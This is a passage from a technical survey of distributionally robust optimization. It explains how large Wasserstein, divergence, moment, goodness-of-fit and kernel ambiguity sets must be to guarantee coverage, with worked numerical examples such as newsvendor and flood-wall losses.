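As N grows with β fixed, ε goes to zero and the gap between the outer terms closes. But at each sample size the ball can still miss P with probability up to β, so this does not prove that the certificate converges for a decision-maker who keeps collecting data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore let the failure probability fall with N. They require that the β_N have a finite sum and that the radius still go to zero, and they suggest β_N = exp(−√N). These probabilities sum to less than 2, so the expected number of sample sizes at which the ball misses P is also less than 2. With probability one, the ball therefore misses P only finitely often, and the inequalities above hold from some sample size onwards.

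The theorem also covers losses that are not Lipschitz. The certificate converges to J* if the loss grows at most linearly in ξ and is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it takes the higher value at a jump. Suppose a flood wall fails only when the river rises above 13, and the river always stands at 13. The true probability of failure is 0, but a ball of any positive radius contains a distribution with the river slightly above 13, under which the wall always fails. The certificate therefore stays at 1 however many observations arrive. If the wall also failed at exactly 13, the true probability would be 1 and the certificate would be correct. For the decisions themselves to converge, the loss must satisfy a similar condition in x.

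The radius in this formula shrinks more slowly when the failure probability also shrinks with N than when it is fixed. With β_N = exp(−√N), the logarithm grows like √N, so in three or more dimensions the radius falls like N^(−1/(2d)) instead of N^(−1/d).

### Why the dimension matters

The exponent 1/d comes from the Wasserstein distance, not from this particular proof. Suppose P is uniform on the unit cube in d dimensions, and measure the distance between two points by the largest difference in any coordinate. Given any N points, the region within distance t of each one is a cube with side 2t and volume (2t)^d, so the N cubes cover at most N(2t)^d of the unit cube. A random draw from P is therefore more than t away from the nearest point with probability at least 1 − N(2t)^d.

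Any transport plan from P to a distribution on these points has to carry each bit of mass at least as far as the nearest one. Adding up the probabilities for t from 0 to N^(−1/d)/2, where the covered volume reaches 1, gives

average distance ≥ (d/(d+1)) · N^(−1/d)/2.

With 1,000 points in five dimensions, the bound is about 0.105. Halving it takes 2^d times as many points, which means 32 times as many in five dimensions and about 1,000 times as many in ten. In 100 dimensions, a single point at the centre of the cube is on average 0.495 away from a random draw, and 1,000 points cannot bring the average below 0.462.

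This bound holds for every possible sample, not just on average. If P is uniform on the five-dimensional cube, a ball of radius 0.10 centered on the empirical distribution of 1,000 observations never contains P. Reweighting or moving the observations would not help. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, trace the argument to Richard Dudley's work in the 1960s and remark that random samples achieve the same rate as the best possible choice of N points surprisingly often.

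By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, the Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in expected value over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. One such function is the distance to the nearest observation. Its sample average is zero, but its average under P is at least 0.105 in the example, so a ball that contains P must have a radius of at least 0.105. Such a ball has to protect against this function as a possible loss, even though the function has a separate dip at each of the 1,000 observations and nobody could have specified it before seeing the data.

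In one dimension, gaps between observations matter little, and the rate is set by random error in the share of the sample that falls in each place. Suppose P puts half its mass on each of two points at distance 1. The share of the sample at the first point typically differs from one half by an amount of order 1/√N, and that much mass has to be moved a distance of 1. Fournier and Guillin use this example to show that no general bound can fall faster than 1/√N.

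Their upper bound accounts for both kinds of error by comparing P with the sample at many scales, a method that they adapted from Dereich, Scheutzow and Schottstedt. In the unit cube it works roughly as follows:

1. Cut the cube in half along every axis, then cut the pieces in the same way, and so on. Level ℓ has 2^(dℓ) small cubes with side 2^(−ℓ).
2. At each level, the share of observations in a small cube differs by chance from the cube's true probability. Over K small cubes, these differences add up to at most √(K/N) on average.
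3. Correct the differences by moving mass between neighbouring cubes. At level ℓ the mass travels about 2^(−ℓ), so the cost is about 2^(−ℓ) · √(2^(dℓ)/N), or 2^((d/2 − 1)ℓ)/√N.
4. Stop when there are about as many small cubes as observations. Each cube then has a side of about N^(−1/d), and rearranging the mass inside the cubes costs no more than that.

In one dimension, each finer level contributes less than the one before, so the coarsest levels dominate and the total is of order 1/√N. In two dimensions, every level contributes about the same amount and the number of levels grows like log N, so the total is of order log N/√N. In three or more dimensions, the finest level contributes the most, an amount of order N^(−1/d). At least part of the logarithmic factor in two dimensions is necessary, because Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády showed that the distance is of order √(log N/N) for the uniform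 distribution on a square.

### The radius in numbers

Calculating a radius requires values for the constants. In *Convergence of the Empirical Measure in Expected Wasserstein Distance*, Fournier (2022) reports that earlier proofs give rather large constants, and reworks the calculations to obtain smaller ones. The results bound the mean of W(P, P_N), not its tail. If P is supported on a cube with side 1 and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the mean distance is at most 2.42/N^(1/2) in one dimension, 3.72/N^(1/3) in three and 2.09/N^(1/5) in five. According to *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (2026), practitioners take their values from Fournier's tables.

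A second step turns a bound on the mean into a bound that holds with probability 1 − β. Replacing one observation moves a mass of 1/N over a distance of at most 1, so it changes W(P, P_N) by at most 1/N. McDiarmid's inequality says that a function of N independent observations with this property exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to β gives the radius

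ε = (bound on the mean distance) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

Boissard and Le Gouic (2014), in *On the Mean Speed of Convergence of Empirical and Occupation Measures*, also treat the mean distance separately from the concentration around it, and Weed and Bach prove the concentration step for any bounded space. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2021) combines a mean bound with a concentration inequality to get explicit constants.

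For 1,000 observations in five dimensions, the bound on the mean is 2.09 × 1,000^(−1/5) ≈ 0.525. At β = 0.05 the second term is √(ln(20)/2,000) ≈ 0.039, so the radius is about 0.56. The table gives the corresponding figures for other dimensions.

| Dimension | Bound on the mean distance, N = 1,000 | Radius at β = 0.05 | Volume bound for any 1,000 points | Observations that bring the bound on the mean to 0.1 |
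|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.115 | 0.0003 | about 590 |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.230 | 0.011 | about 5,300 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 0.411 | 0.038 | about 51,000 |
| 5 | 0.525 | 0.564 | 0.105 | about 4 million |
| 9 | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.209 | about 220 billion |

A radius of 0.56 is very large on a cube with side 1. Suppose the five quantities are the demands for five products, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the first product's demand averages 0.5 in the sample. Raising that demand to 1 in every observation, or lowering it to 0, moves the mass by 0.5 on average. The ball therefore contains a distribution under which the first product's demand is always at its maximum and another under which it is always zero. If the loss depends only on that demand, and either always increases or always decreases with it, the certificate is the worst possible loss, the same bound we would have without the thousand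 observations.

The radius is proportional to the width of the support, the range of values the data can take. If each demand can range from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 1, all distances are 200 times as large and the radius is about 113 units. *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes* (2019) gives this dependence explicitly. Assuming an unnecessarily wide range therefore makes the ball larger.

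The confidence level affects the radius much less. Cutting β from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent adds only 0.02, because β appears just in the second term. Even β = exp(−√N), which is about 2 in 100 trillion at N = 1,000, raises that term only from 0.039 to 0.126. With this β, the second term falls like N^(−1/4). When d is 4 or more, that is at least as fast as the bound on the mean falls, so the two-part radius also avoids the slowdown in the convergence theorem.

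In robotics, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a two-part radius of this kind in *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*. They write that, to their knowledge, all earlier sampling-based planners with Wasserstein sets treated the radius as a tuning parameter instead of computing one that guarantees coverage, probably because of the data and computation a formal guarantee requires. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn themselves recommend setting the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap in practice.

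### Loose constants and the true rate

Some of this caution comes from the proofs and some from the problem itself. Better mathematics can remove only the first part.

The constants have improved a good deal. Boissard and Le Gouic's bound works in any space that a limited number of small balls can cover, but its constant for the five-dimensional cube is about 36, compared with Fournier's 2.09. With 1,000 observations, their bound on the mean distance is 8.9, which is uninformative because no two points of the cube are more than 1 apart. The constants c₁ and c₂ in the tail bound are also loose. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that with the values from Fournier and Guillin's proof, the ball misses P with a probability far below β.

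Fournier also asks how much smaller the constants could be. For observations drawn from a uniform distribution, a result of Luschgy and Pagès implies that, for large N, the mean distance is at least about Γ(1 + 1/d)/2 · N^(−1/d), where Γ is the gamma function. In five dimensions the factor Γ(1 + 1/d)/2 is 0.46, slightly above the 0.42 that the volume argument gives for optimally placed points. Fournier concludes that the constants are at most 5.6 times too large for this norm in four or more dimensions, and at most 15.4 times too large for the Euclidean norm in eight or more. Fournier hopes that both figures are pessimistic.

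A factor of five in the constant greatly changes the required sample size. In five dimensions, bringing Fournier's bound down to 0.1 takes about 4 million observations, while the volume argument rules out a distance of 0.1 only for samples smaller than about 1,260. The sample size needed for the uniform distribution lies between these figures, which differ by a factor of more than 3,000. In nine dimensions, the volume argument alone implies a need for more than 750,000 observations, so even the best possible constant would leave most decision-makers without enough data.

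In one dimension the bound is easy to tighten, because the Wasserstein distance equals the area between the cumulative distribution functions of P and the sample. At a value where P's function equals F, the average gap between the two functions is at most √(F(1 − F)/N), which never exceeds 1/(2√N). On a range of length 1, the mean distance is therefore at most 0.5/√N, about a fifth of Fournier's 2.42/√N. With 1,000 observations, the radius falls from 0.115 to 0.055, and most of the smaller radius comes from the term for β.

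Even with tighter constants, the radius would still be somewhat conservative. As the builder's example showed, a certificate can be high enough even when the ball misses P, so a radius that ensures coverage may be larger than reliability requires. The formula also gives the same radius for every sample of size N, whether the observations cluster tightly or spread over the whole cube.

### Data with fewer effective dimensions

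The volume argument assumes that P fills the cube, but many real distributions do not. If one factor drives the demand for all five products, the observations may lie close to a curve, and far fewer points are enough to represent them.

Weed and Bach make this precise by counting how many balls of diameter δ it takes to cover almost all the mass of P. If the number grows like δ^(−m) as δ shrinks, the distribution behaves as if it had m dimensions. For m above 2, the mean distance falls at a rate close to N^(−1/m), regardless of d. For example, a distribution on a smooth three-dimensional surface in 50-dimensional space has a rate close to N^(−1/3). If P puts all its mass on finitely many points, the rate is 1/√N.

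They also show that the rate can change as data accumulate. Suppose P lives on m small balls of radius Δ in a space of diameter 1. At first, the error depends mainly on how well the sample estimates each ball's probability, and the mean distance is at most 12√(m/N) for any N up to m/(2Δ)². The positions inside the balls start to matter only in larger samples. With ten balls of radius 0.01, the 1/√N rate lasts up to 25,000 observations, where the bound is 0.24, compared with 0.59 from Fournier's general bound for nine dimensions.

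These results explain why the empirical distribution often does better than the worst case, but they seldom give a usable radius. Weed and Bach prove, for instance, that data within a distance η of a three-dimensional set follow the N^(−1/3) rate until N reaches about (3η)^(−3), which is about 37,000 observations for η = 0.01. But the constant in the theorem is about 91, so even at the end of that range the bound is 2.7, in a space where no distance exceeds 1. The analyst would also have to know in advance that the data lie near such a set. Estimating the dimension from the same sample would add error, which the failure probability would have to include.

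If the problem's structure allows, the analyst can build several low-dimensional balls instead of one high-dimensional ball. Gracia and colleagues do this for their robots and report that it often cuts the data and computation required by orders of magnitude.

### Heavier tails

If P does not satisfy the light-tail assumption, a radius with guaranteed coverage can still exist, but it depends on how many moments of P are finite. Fournier and Guillin show that when E_P[‖ξ‖^q] is finite for some q > 1, the bound on the mean distance gains a second term of order N^(−(q−1)/q), except at a few borderline values of q. This term reflects values so rare that the sample is likely to miss them. A distribution whose tail falls like 1/t^q has mass of about 1/N beyond distance N^(1/q). The probability that no observation lies that far out does not vanish as N grows, and when none does, a transport plan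 has to move that mass a distance of about N^(1/q).

In one dimension this term sets the rate whenever q is below 2. In five dimensions it does so only when q is below 1.25, because the N^(−1/5) rate is already so slow. Heavy tails therefore slow the rate less in high dimensions, where even a distribution with infinite variance can have the same rate as a bounded one.

For unbounded data, Fournier's bound replaces the width of the cube with twice the q-th root of E_P[‖ξ‖^q] and multiplies the result by a correction factor. In five dimensions, this factor is 4 if the analyst uses q = 2.9, 2 if q = 6.5 and 1.25 if q = 26.6.

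Heavy tails also make the radius grow faster as the required confidence rises. When P has only q finite moments, with q above 2, the probability that the distance exceeds ε falls like a power of ε instead of exponentially, and the tail's contribution to the radius grows roughly like β^(−1/q). With three finite moments, cutting β from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent multiplies that contribution by about 4.6. On a bounded range, the same change multiplies the β term by only 1.6.

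In each of these cases, the radius depends on the width of P's support, a moment of P or the constant A, none of which the analyst observes. Gracia and colleagues estimate the moment from the sample and set aside part of the failure probability for estimation error. But their estimate still relies on a known bound on the width of the support, and the sample moment can be much smaller than the true moment if the sample misses rare extreme values.

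## How large must sets built from divergences, moments or kernels be?

The Wasserstein radius shrinks slowly in high dimensions because the ball's guarantee holds for every loss that is not too steep. Sets based on less detailed comparisons of distributions can shrink at a rate that does not depend on the dimension d, but either the random quantity must take only a few values, or the set never shrinks to the true distribution, or the certificate is available only for some losses.

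### Few possible values: the chi-square radius

Suppose the uncertain quantity can take only k known values. For example, a repair shop that receives between 0 and 9 calls a day has k = 10. Write p_j for the true probability of value j and p̂_j for its share of the N observations. A φ-divergence ball contains the true distribution when the sum of p̂_j · φ(p_j/p̂_j) is at most r. Ben-Tal and colleagues took the radius from the large-sample behaviour of the sum, which follows in three steps:

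1. In a large sample every ratio p_j/p̂_j is close to 1, so a second-order expansion of φ around 1 is accurate. The constant term is φ(1) = 0, and the linear terms cancel because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. This leaves (φ''(1)/2) · Σ (p_j − p̂_j)²/p̂_j.
2. Each share is an average of N zeros and ones, so the scaled errors √N(p̂_j − p_j)/√p_j are approximately normal. There are k of them, but the shares add up to 1, so only k − 1 can vary freely. The sum of their squares behaves like the sum of the squares of k − 1 independent standard normal variables, whose distribution is called chi-square with k − 1 degrees of freedom.
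3. The divergence multiplied by 2N/φ''(1) therefore has approximately this chi-square distribution. The ball contains P with probability close to 1 − β if the radius is

r = φ''(1) · (the 1 − β quantile of chi-square with k − 1 degrees of freedom) / (2N).

The derivation requires φ to be twice continuously differentiable near 1, a condition that *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) restates. The total variation distance, with φ(s) = |s − 1|, fails this condition because it has a kink at 1. However, the sum of the absolute errors is at most the square root of the chi-square divergence, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the square root of the chi-square radius can be used as the radius for total variation.

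For k = 10 and β = 0.05 the quantile is 16.92. With N = 100, the radius is 0.085 for relative entropy, where φ''(1) = 1, and 0.169 for the chi-square divergence, where φ''(1) = 2. The square-root formula for the chi-square ball then puts the worst case √16.92 ≈ 4.1 standard errors above the sample average, or 11.1 with k = 100 and a suitably larger sample. The ball covers the whole list of probabilities, so its guarantee holds for every loss at once. *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) shows that one degree of freedom can be enough for a single expected loss.

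### Guarantees at the actual sample size

The chi-square radius is only approximate at any given N. Bertsimas and colleagues report that statisticians usually rely on it when each value has appeared more than five times. For some balls, no radius gives a guarantee for every P. If one value has a true probability of 1 per cent, a sample of 100 will not include it 37 per cent of the time. A relative-entropy or chi-square ball of any radius then does not contain P, as with the builder's ten dry days.

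The likelihood set, which uses relative entropy in the reverse direction, does not have this problem. It contains every distribution Q for which D(P_N‖Q) = Σ p̂_j log(p̂_j/q_j) is at most r. Its chi-square radius is the same, because φ''(1) is again 1. As *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) points out, N·D(P_N‖Q) is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The set with r = 0.085 and N = 100 therefore contains the distributions that make the data at least 1/4,700 as likely as the empirical distribution does.

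The classical finite-sample bound comes from the method of types, where a type is one possible list of shares. The probability of drawing type T from P equals the probability of drawing it from T itself, multiplied by e^(−N·D(T‖P)), so it is at most e^(−N·D(T‖P)). Each of the k counts lies between 0 and N, so there are at most (N+1)^k types. Adding up the types outside the radius gives

probability that the set misses P ≤ (N+1)^k · e^(−Nr).

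Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives r = (k ln(N+1) + ln(1/β))/N. In the example this is (46.15 + 3.00)/100 ≈ 0.49, almost six times the chi-square radius. Nearly all of it comes from the count of types, (N+1)^k, which is too high because it includes combinations of the k counts that do not add up to N. The correct number is about 4.3 trillion, not 10²⁰, and using it lowers the radius to 0.32.

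Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, avoids counting types altogether. Sort the observations with a series of yes-or-no questions: is it the last value, and if not, is it the one before, and so on. The relative entropy splits into k − 1 parts, one for each question. Agrawal shows that each part contributes a factor of at most 1/(1 − t) to the average of e^(tN·D(P_N‖P)), for t between 0 and 1. Markov's inequality and the best choice of t then give, for any r above (k − 1)/N,

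probability that the set misses P ≤ e^(−Nr) · (eNr/(k − 1))^(k−1).

| Source of the radius (k = 10, N = 100, β = 0.05) | Radius | Proven at N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square limit | 0.085 | no |
| Agrawal's bound | 0.185 | yes |
| Method of types, exact count | 0.32 | yes |
| Method of types, (N+1)^k | 0.49 | yes |

An analyst needs about 220 observations to bring the guaranteed radius down to 0.085 with Agrawal's bound, and about 830 with the usual method of types. Part of the remaining gap to the large-sample limit reflects how small samples behave rather than looseness in the bound. In the limit each question contributes only a factor of 1/√(1 − t), but this factor is too small to be a valid bound for small samples. With two tosses of a fair coin and t = ½, the true average is 1.5, while 1/√(1 − ½) is 1.41.

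### How the likelihood set fails

In September 2026, Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, applied an exact formula to the probability that the likelihood set misses P. The formula itself goes back to a 1984 paper by Imre Csiszár. It holds at every N:

−ln(probability of a miss) = N · D(ω‖P) + T.

Here ω is the distribution of a single observation, given that the set does not contain P. The term T measures how strongly the observations depend on one another under the same condition. It is the relative entropy of their joint distribution with respect to the distribution of N independent draws from ω, so it is zero if the observations are independent.

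Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate both terms. If r is below ln 2, the set misses P when both tosses land the same way, which has probability ½. Given a miss, each toss by itself is equally likely to be heads or tails, so ω = P and the first term is zero. But the second toss always matches the first. Two heads and two tails each have probability ½, where independent tosses would give each ¼, so T = ln 2. This equals −ln ½, the negative log of the probability of a miss.

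The same holds whenever all k values are equally likely. The first value is overrepresented in some misses and the second in others, so a single observation still follows P when averaged over all misses. Dependence then accounts for the whole exponent. For a population with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Balsubramani found that dependence accounts for 88 per cent at N = 10 and 99.9 per cent at N = 80. The share is much smaller if failure means that one particular sample average is too low by an amount that has a 5 per cent chance of occurring. By Balsubramani's formula for that case, dependence accounts for only about 29 per cent in large samples, because all such failures shift the observations in the same direction. The failure probability of a coverage set is thus a sum over many directions in which the shares can be wrong, and most of these directions may have little effect on a given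 loss.

Balsubramani also computed the coverage exactly, by adding up the probabilities of all possible samples, for three to five values and N from 10 to 80. The chi-square radius gave slightly too little coverage in small samples, for example 92 per cent instead of 95 with four or five values and ten observations. By N = 80 its coverage was within one percentage point of the target. The method-of-types radius was 2.5 to 5.5 times the smallest radius that would have achieved the target, and its coverage was always at least 99.99 per cent. These calculations require P, which a decision-maker does not know, so they can be used to test a rule for the radius but not to choose the radius in practice.

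All the divergence radii grow with k. The mean of a chi-square variable equals its degrees of freedom, so for large k the relative-entropy radius is close to k/(2N), and the confidence level has little effect on it. *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean* (Agrawal, 2022) proves that the divergence also concentrates around its mean at finite N. If an analyst divides continuous data into cells, k grows with the dimension. Five demands with ten levels each give k = 100,000. With 1,000 observations the radius would be about 50, and the likelihood set would then contain distributions that give everything in the sample a combined probability of e^(−50).

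### Moment sets

Delage and Ye's set restricts only the mean and the covariance, so it needs no list of possible values. Let μ̂ and Σ̂ be the sample mean and covariance matrix. In the form that Bertsimas and colleagues give, the set contains every distribution Q with

(E_Q[ξ] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E_Q[ξ] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁ and γ₃Σ̂ ≤ E_Q[(ξ − μ̂)(ξ − μ̂)ᵀ] ≤ γ₂Σ̂.

The first condition confines the mean under Q to an ellipsoid. The mean of any weighted sum of the d quantities, such as the return on a portfolio, must then lie within √γ₁ sample standard deviations of its sample mean. The second condition keeps the average squared deviation of every such sum between γ₃ and γ₂ times its sample variance. As N grows, γ₁ falls to 0 while γ₂ and γ₃ approach 1.

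A simplified case, in which the true covariance is known, shows how the margin for the mean depends on N. Rescale the data so that the covariance is the identity matrix, and suppose that no observation can then lie further than R from the true mean. The expected squared error of the sample mean is d/N, so the expected error is at most √(d/N). Replacing one observation moves the sample mean by at most 2R/N. McDiarmid's inequality then implies that with probability at least 1 − β the error is no more than

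√(d/N) + R√(2 ln(1/β)/N).

Delage and Ye prove bounds of this kind for data in a bounded region and add a margin because the covariance is also estimated. For five independent demands, each uniform between 0 and 1, R is √15 ≈ 3.87. With N = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the simplified bound is 0.37 standard deviations, or 0.11 on the original scale, so the set limits each demand's mean to within 0.11 of its sample mean. The Wasserstein ball with guaranteed coverage from the same number of observations allowed any mean from 0 to 1.

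For many losses, however, the certificate stops improving long before all the data have been used. Suppose the river level is equally likely to be 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12, and the wall fails at 13, so the true probability of failure is zero. Even after unlimited observations, the moment set contains every distribution with mean 10 and variance 2. One of these puts probability 2/11 on 13 and 9/11 on 9⅓, so the certificate never falls below 18 per cent. The Wasserstein certificate for the same wall goes to zero as its radius shrinks.

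If the loss depends only on the quantities and their pairwise products, the mean and covariance determine its expected value, so no needed information is lost. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the certificate converges for such losses and give a counterexample showing that it does not always converge. They also note that the bootstrap gives much smaller margins than Delage and Ye's formulas, although its coverage is exact only in the limit.

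### Every distribution that passes a test

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a given distribution. At significance level β, it rejects the true distribution with probability at most β, so the set of all distributions that pass the test has coverage of at least 1 − β. Bertsimas and colleagues build their ambiguity sets this way and call the method robust sample average approximation. Conversely, any set with coverage 1 − β defines a test that rejects the distributions outside it. For a quantity with finitely many values, the likelihood set corresponds to the G-test.

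In one dimension the best-known example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution function of the hypothetical distribution and that of the sample. A distribution passes if its function stays inside a band of constant width around the sample's. If ξ has a continuous distribution P with cumulative function F, then F(ξ) is uniform between 0 and 1, so the largest gap between F and the sample's function has the same distribution for every continuous P. The analyst can therefore find the threshold for a given N by simulating uniform numbers, without estimating any moment or constant of P. If P is not continuous, the threshold is still valid but may be larger than necessary. At β = 0.05 the threshold is about 1.36/√N, or 0.043 for 1,000 observations.

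Suppose the loss rises with demand, and demand cannot exceed 1. The worst case lowers the cumulative function by 0.043 wherever possible, which moves the lowest 4.3 per cent of the mass to 1. If the loss equals demand and the data are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the worst-case mean is about 0.042 above the sample average. The tightened Wasserstein ball in one dimension would add 0.055.

If demand has no upper limit, the opponent can move that 4.3 per cent as far as they like. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the worst case is then infinite for any continuous, unbounded loss, including the newsvendor's. They fix this by adding a second test, on the mean of a function that grows at least as fast as the loss. A distribution must pass both tests, and their failure probabilities must sum to at most β. Other tests give sets of other shapes; *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) mentions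 the Anderson–Darling test as an alternative to divergences.

With several quantities, an analyst can test each one separately and divide β among the tests. This widens the bands only slightly, from 0.043 to 0.051 for five quantities and 1,000 observations. But the tests do not restrict how the quantities move together. If two products share a warehouse, the set includes distributions in which their demands always peak on the same day, however many observations show otherwise. The certificate still converges if the loss is a sum of separate functions of each quantity. If the analyst knows that the quantities are independent, their separate distributions determine the joint one. *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2014) develops sets for this case.

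For the general case, robust sample average approximation introduces a test of the whole joint distribution. The test compares the hypothetical distribution with the sample on the expected value of max(a·ξ − b, 0), for all weights a and thresholds b up to a fixed size, and on the average squared length of ξ. Together these expectations identify a distribution with finite second moments. For bounded data, the certificates converge for losses that are sufficiently continuous in the decision. Bertsimas and colleagues derive an exact formula for the test's threshold but use the bootstrap in their experiments, because it gives much tighter values at practical sample sizes.

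### Kernel sets

Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, compare distributions with a kernel. A kernel κ(x, y) measures the similarity of two points. The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), for example, is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Weighted sums of copies of κ centred at different points, together with the limits of such sums, form a space of functions. The norm ‖f‖ of a sum f = Σ a_i κ(x_i, ·) is the square root of Σ a_i a_j κ(x_i, x_j) over all pairs i, j. With a Gaussian kernel, a function with sharp features has a large norm.

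The maximum mean discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference in expected value over all functions with norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space. The Wasserstein distance uses all functions with steepness at most 1. The kernel's class of functions is so much smaller that the radius does not depend on the dimension.

The proof is the same as for the margin of the mean. Treat each observation ξ_i as the function κ(ξ_i, ·), which behaves like a vector in the kernel's space. If κ(x, x) never exceeds 1, this vector has length at most 1. The discrepancy between P and the sample is the distance between the true mean of these vectors and their sample mean. Its expected square is at most 1/N, so its expected value is at most 1/√N. Replacing one observation changes it by at most 2/N, and McDiarmid's inequality gives the radius

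ε = 1/√N + √(2 ln(1/β)/N).

For N = 1,000 and β = 0.05, this is 0.032 + 0.077 ≈ 0.11, whether d is 1 or 1,000. Staib and Jegelka's slightly looser bound has 2/√N as its first term and gives 0.14.

The low radius is useful only if the loss ℓ belongs to the kernel's space. When it does,

worst-case expected loss ≤ sample average + ε‖ℓ‖.

With a Gaussian kernel, every function in the space is bounded and infinitely smooth. The space therefore excludes the newsvendor loss, which has a kink, and the flood-wall loss, which jumps. The set keeps its coverage, but the formula no longer gives a certificate for such losses. For unbounded losses the worst case is infinite, because moving a share m of the mass any distance changes the discrepancy by at most √2·m. A radius of 0.11 thus lets the opponent move almost 8 per cent of the mass arbitrarily far.

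Many kernels are universal, so functions in their space can approximate a wide range of losses as closely as desired. But Staib and Jegelka note that the norm can grow without limit as the approximation improves, and the penalty grows with it. Even a loss that belongs to the space can be hard to bound. In regression, it is also possible for a prediction function f to lie in the space while its squared error does not. For Gaussian kernels, Staib and Jegelka solve this by measuring the squared error with a kernel narrower by a factor of √2. The squared error's norm is then at most ‖f − h‖², where h is the function that generated the outcomes. This bound gives a certificate for kernel ridge regression, a standard method.

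The norm can also make the penalty grow with dimension. For example, a loss might equal 1 at some point and fall away from it as a Gaussian bump of width 0.8σ, slightly narrower than the kernel. A direct calculation gives its norm as about 1.10^d in d dimensions. At N = 1,000, the penalty is therefore 0.18 in five dimensions, 0.73 in twenty and about 1,500 in 100, although the loss never exceeds 1. If the bump is narrower than about 0.71σ, its norm is infinite in every dimension.

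## Must the ball contain the true distribution for the guarantee to hold?

Coverage is sufficient for a valid certificate but not necessary, as the builder's example showed. If the set misses P, the certificate is still valid as long as the set contains a distribution under which the chosen decision's expected cost is at least as high as under P. That distribution need not resemble P in any other way.

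For the sample 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the worst-case mean over a chi-square ball with r = 0.1 is 10.447. If the data came from a uniform distribution between 7.5 and 12.5, the true mean is 10, which is below this bound. The guarantee therefore holds, even though the ball contains only reweightings of the five observations and so cannot contain a continuous distribution. A radius chosen so that the ball contains the true distribution has to allow for errors in all k − 1 free directions, while a single expected loss depends on only one. Three papers from 2016 used this difference to derive rules for a smaller radius.

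### One expected loss has one degree of freedom

Lam starts from the bound that the central limit theorem gives for one fixed decision. If m is the sample average of the losses and v is their sample variance, the true expected loss lies within 1.96·√(v/N) of m in about 95 per cent of large samples. A decision-maker could simply minimize m + 1.96·√(v/N), but the square root need not be convex in the decision even when the loss is, so the problem may be intractable. Lam therefore looks for an ambiguity set whose worst case reproduces this bound, and finds one in a likelihood set that allows only distributions on the observed points. It contains all non-negative weights w₁, …, w_N that sum to 1 and satisfy

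−(1/N) Σ log(N·w_i) ≤ 3.84/(2N),

where 3.84 = 1.96² is the 95 per cent quantile of chi-square with one degree of freedom.

The justification comes from empirical likelihood, a method that Art Owen introduced in 1988. It works as follows:

1. A distribution with weights w_i on the observations gives the observed data a likelihood of w₁ · w₂ · … · w_N. Equal weights of 1/N make this product as large as possible, so the ratio of any other likelihood to the maximum is the product of the N·w_i.
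2. For a proposed value μ of the expected loss, find the highest ratio among all weights with Σ w_i ℓ_i = μ. Calculus gives w_i = 1/(N(1 + λ(ℓ_i − μ))), where λ takes whatever value makes the average equal μ.
3. If μ is close to the sample average, λ is approximately (m − μ)/v. Substituting this into the logarithm of the ratio and multiplying by −2 gives approximately N(m − μ)²/v.
4. When μ is the true expected loss, this expression is the square of the sample average's standardized error. In large samples it therefore follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

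So in about 95 per cent of large samples, the ball contains a reweighting of the data whose average loss equals the true expected loss. The true expected loss then lies between the lowest and highest expected losses over the ball. The ball only has to contain one such reweighting for the guarantee to hold.

For continuous data, the probability that the ball contains the true distribution, called its coverage, is zero at every sample size. If the data can take k = 10 possible values, the coverage in large samples is the probability that a chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom is at most 3.84, which is about 8 per cent. Yet the interval for the expected loss contains the true value 95 per cent of the time. Balsubramani also concluded in 2026 that a ball with small or even zero coverage can still provide the guarantee that coverage was meant to provide.

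Lam tested the two radii on a newsvendor who buys 30 units at 3 each, sells them at 10, recovers 5 for each unsold unit and loses 4 for each unit of unmet demand. Demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 20, cut off at 50 and rounded to k equally spaced values. Lam drew 30 demands, computed a nominal 95 per cent interval for the expected loss and repeated this 1,000 times. With the k − 1 degrees of freedom needed for the ball to cover the true distribution, the interval contained the true expected loss in 99.6 per cent of the samples for k = 5 and in 100.0 per cent for k = 10 or more. With one degree of freedom, the interval contained it in 94 to 95 per cent, about as often as the ordinary central-limit interval.

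The theory predicts these high figures. For k = 10, the coverage radius puts the limits 4.1 standard errors from the sample average, and a normal variable falls outside such limits about once in 25,000 draws. With continuous demand, which has no natural k, the smaller radius succeeded slightly less often than it should in small samples: 91.9 per cent of the time with 20 observations, 92.8 with 30 and 94.5 with 50.

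### When the data also choose the decision

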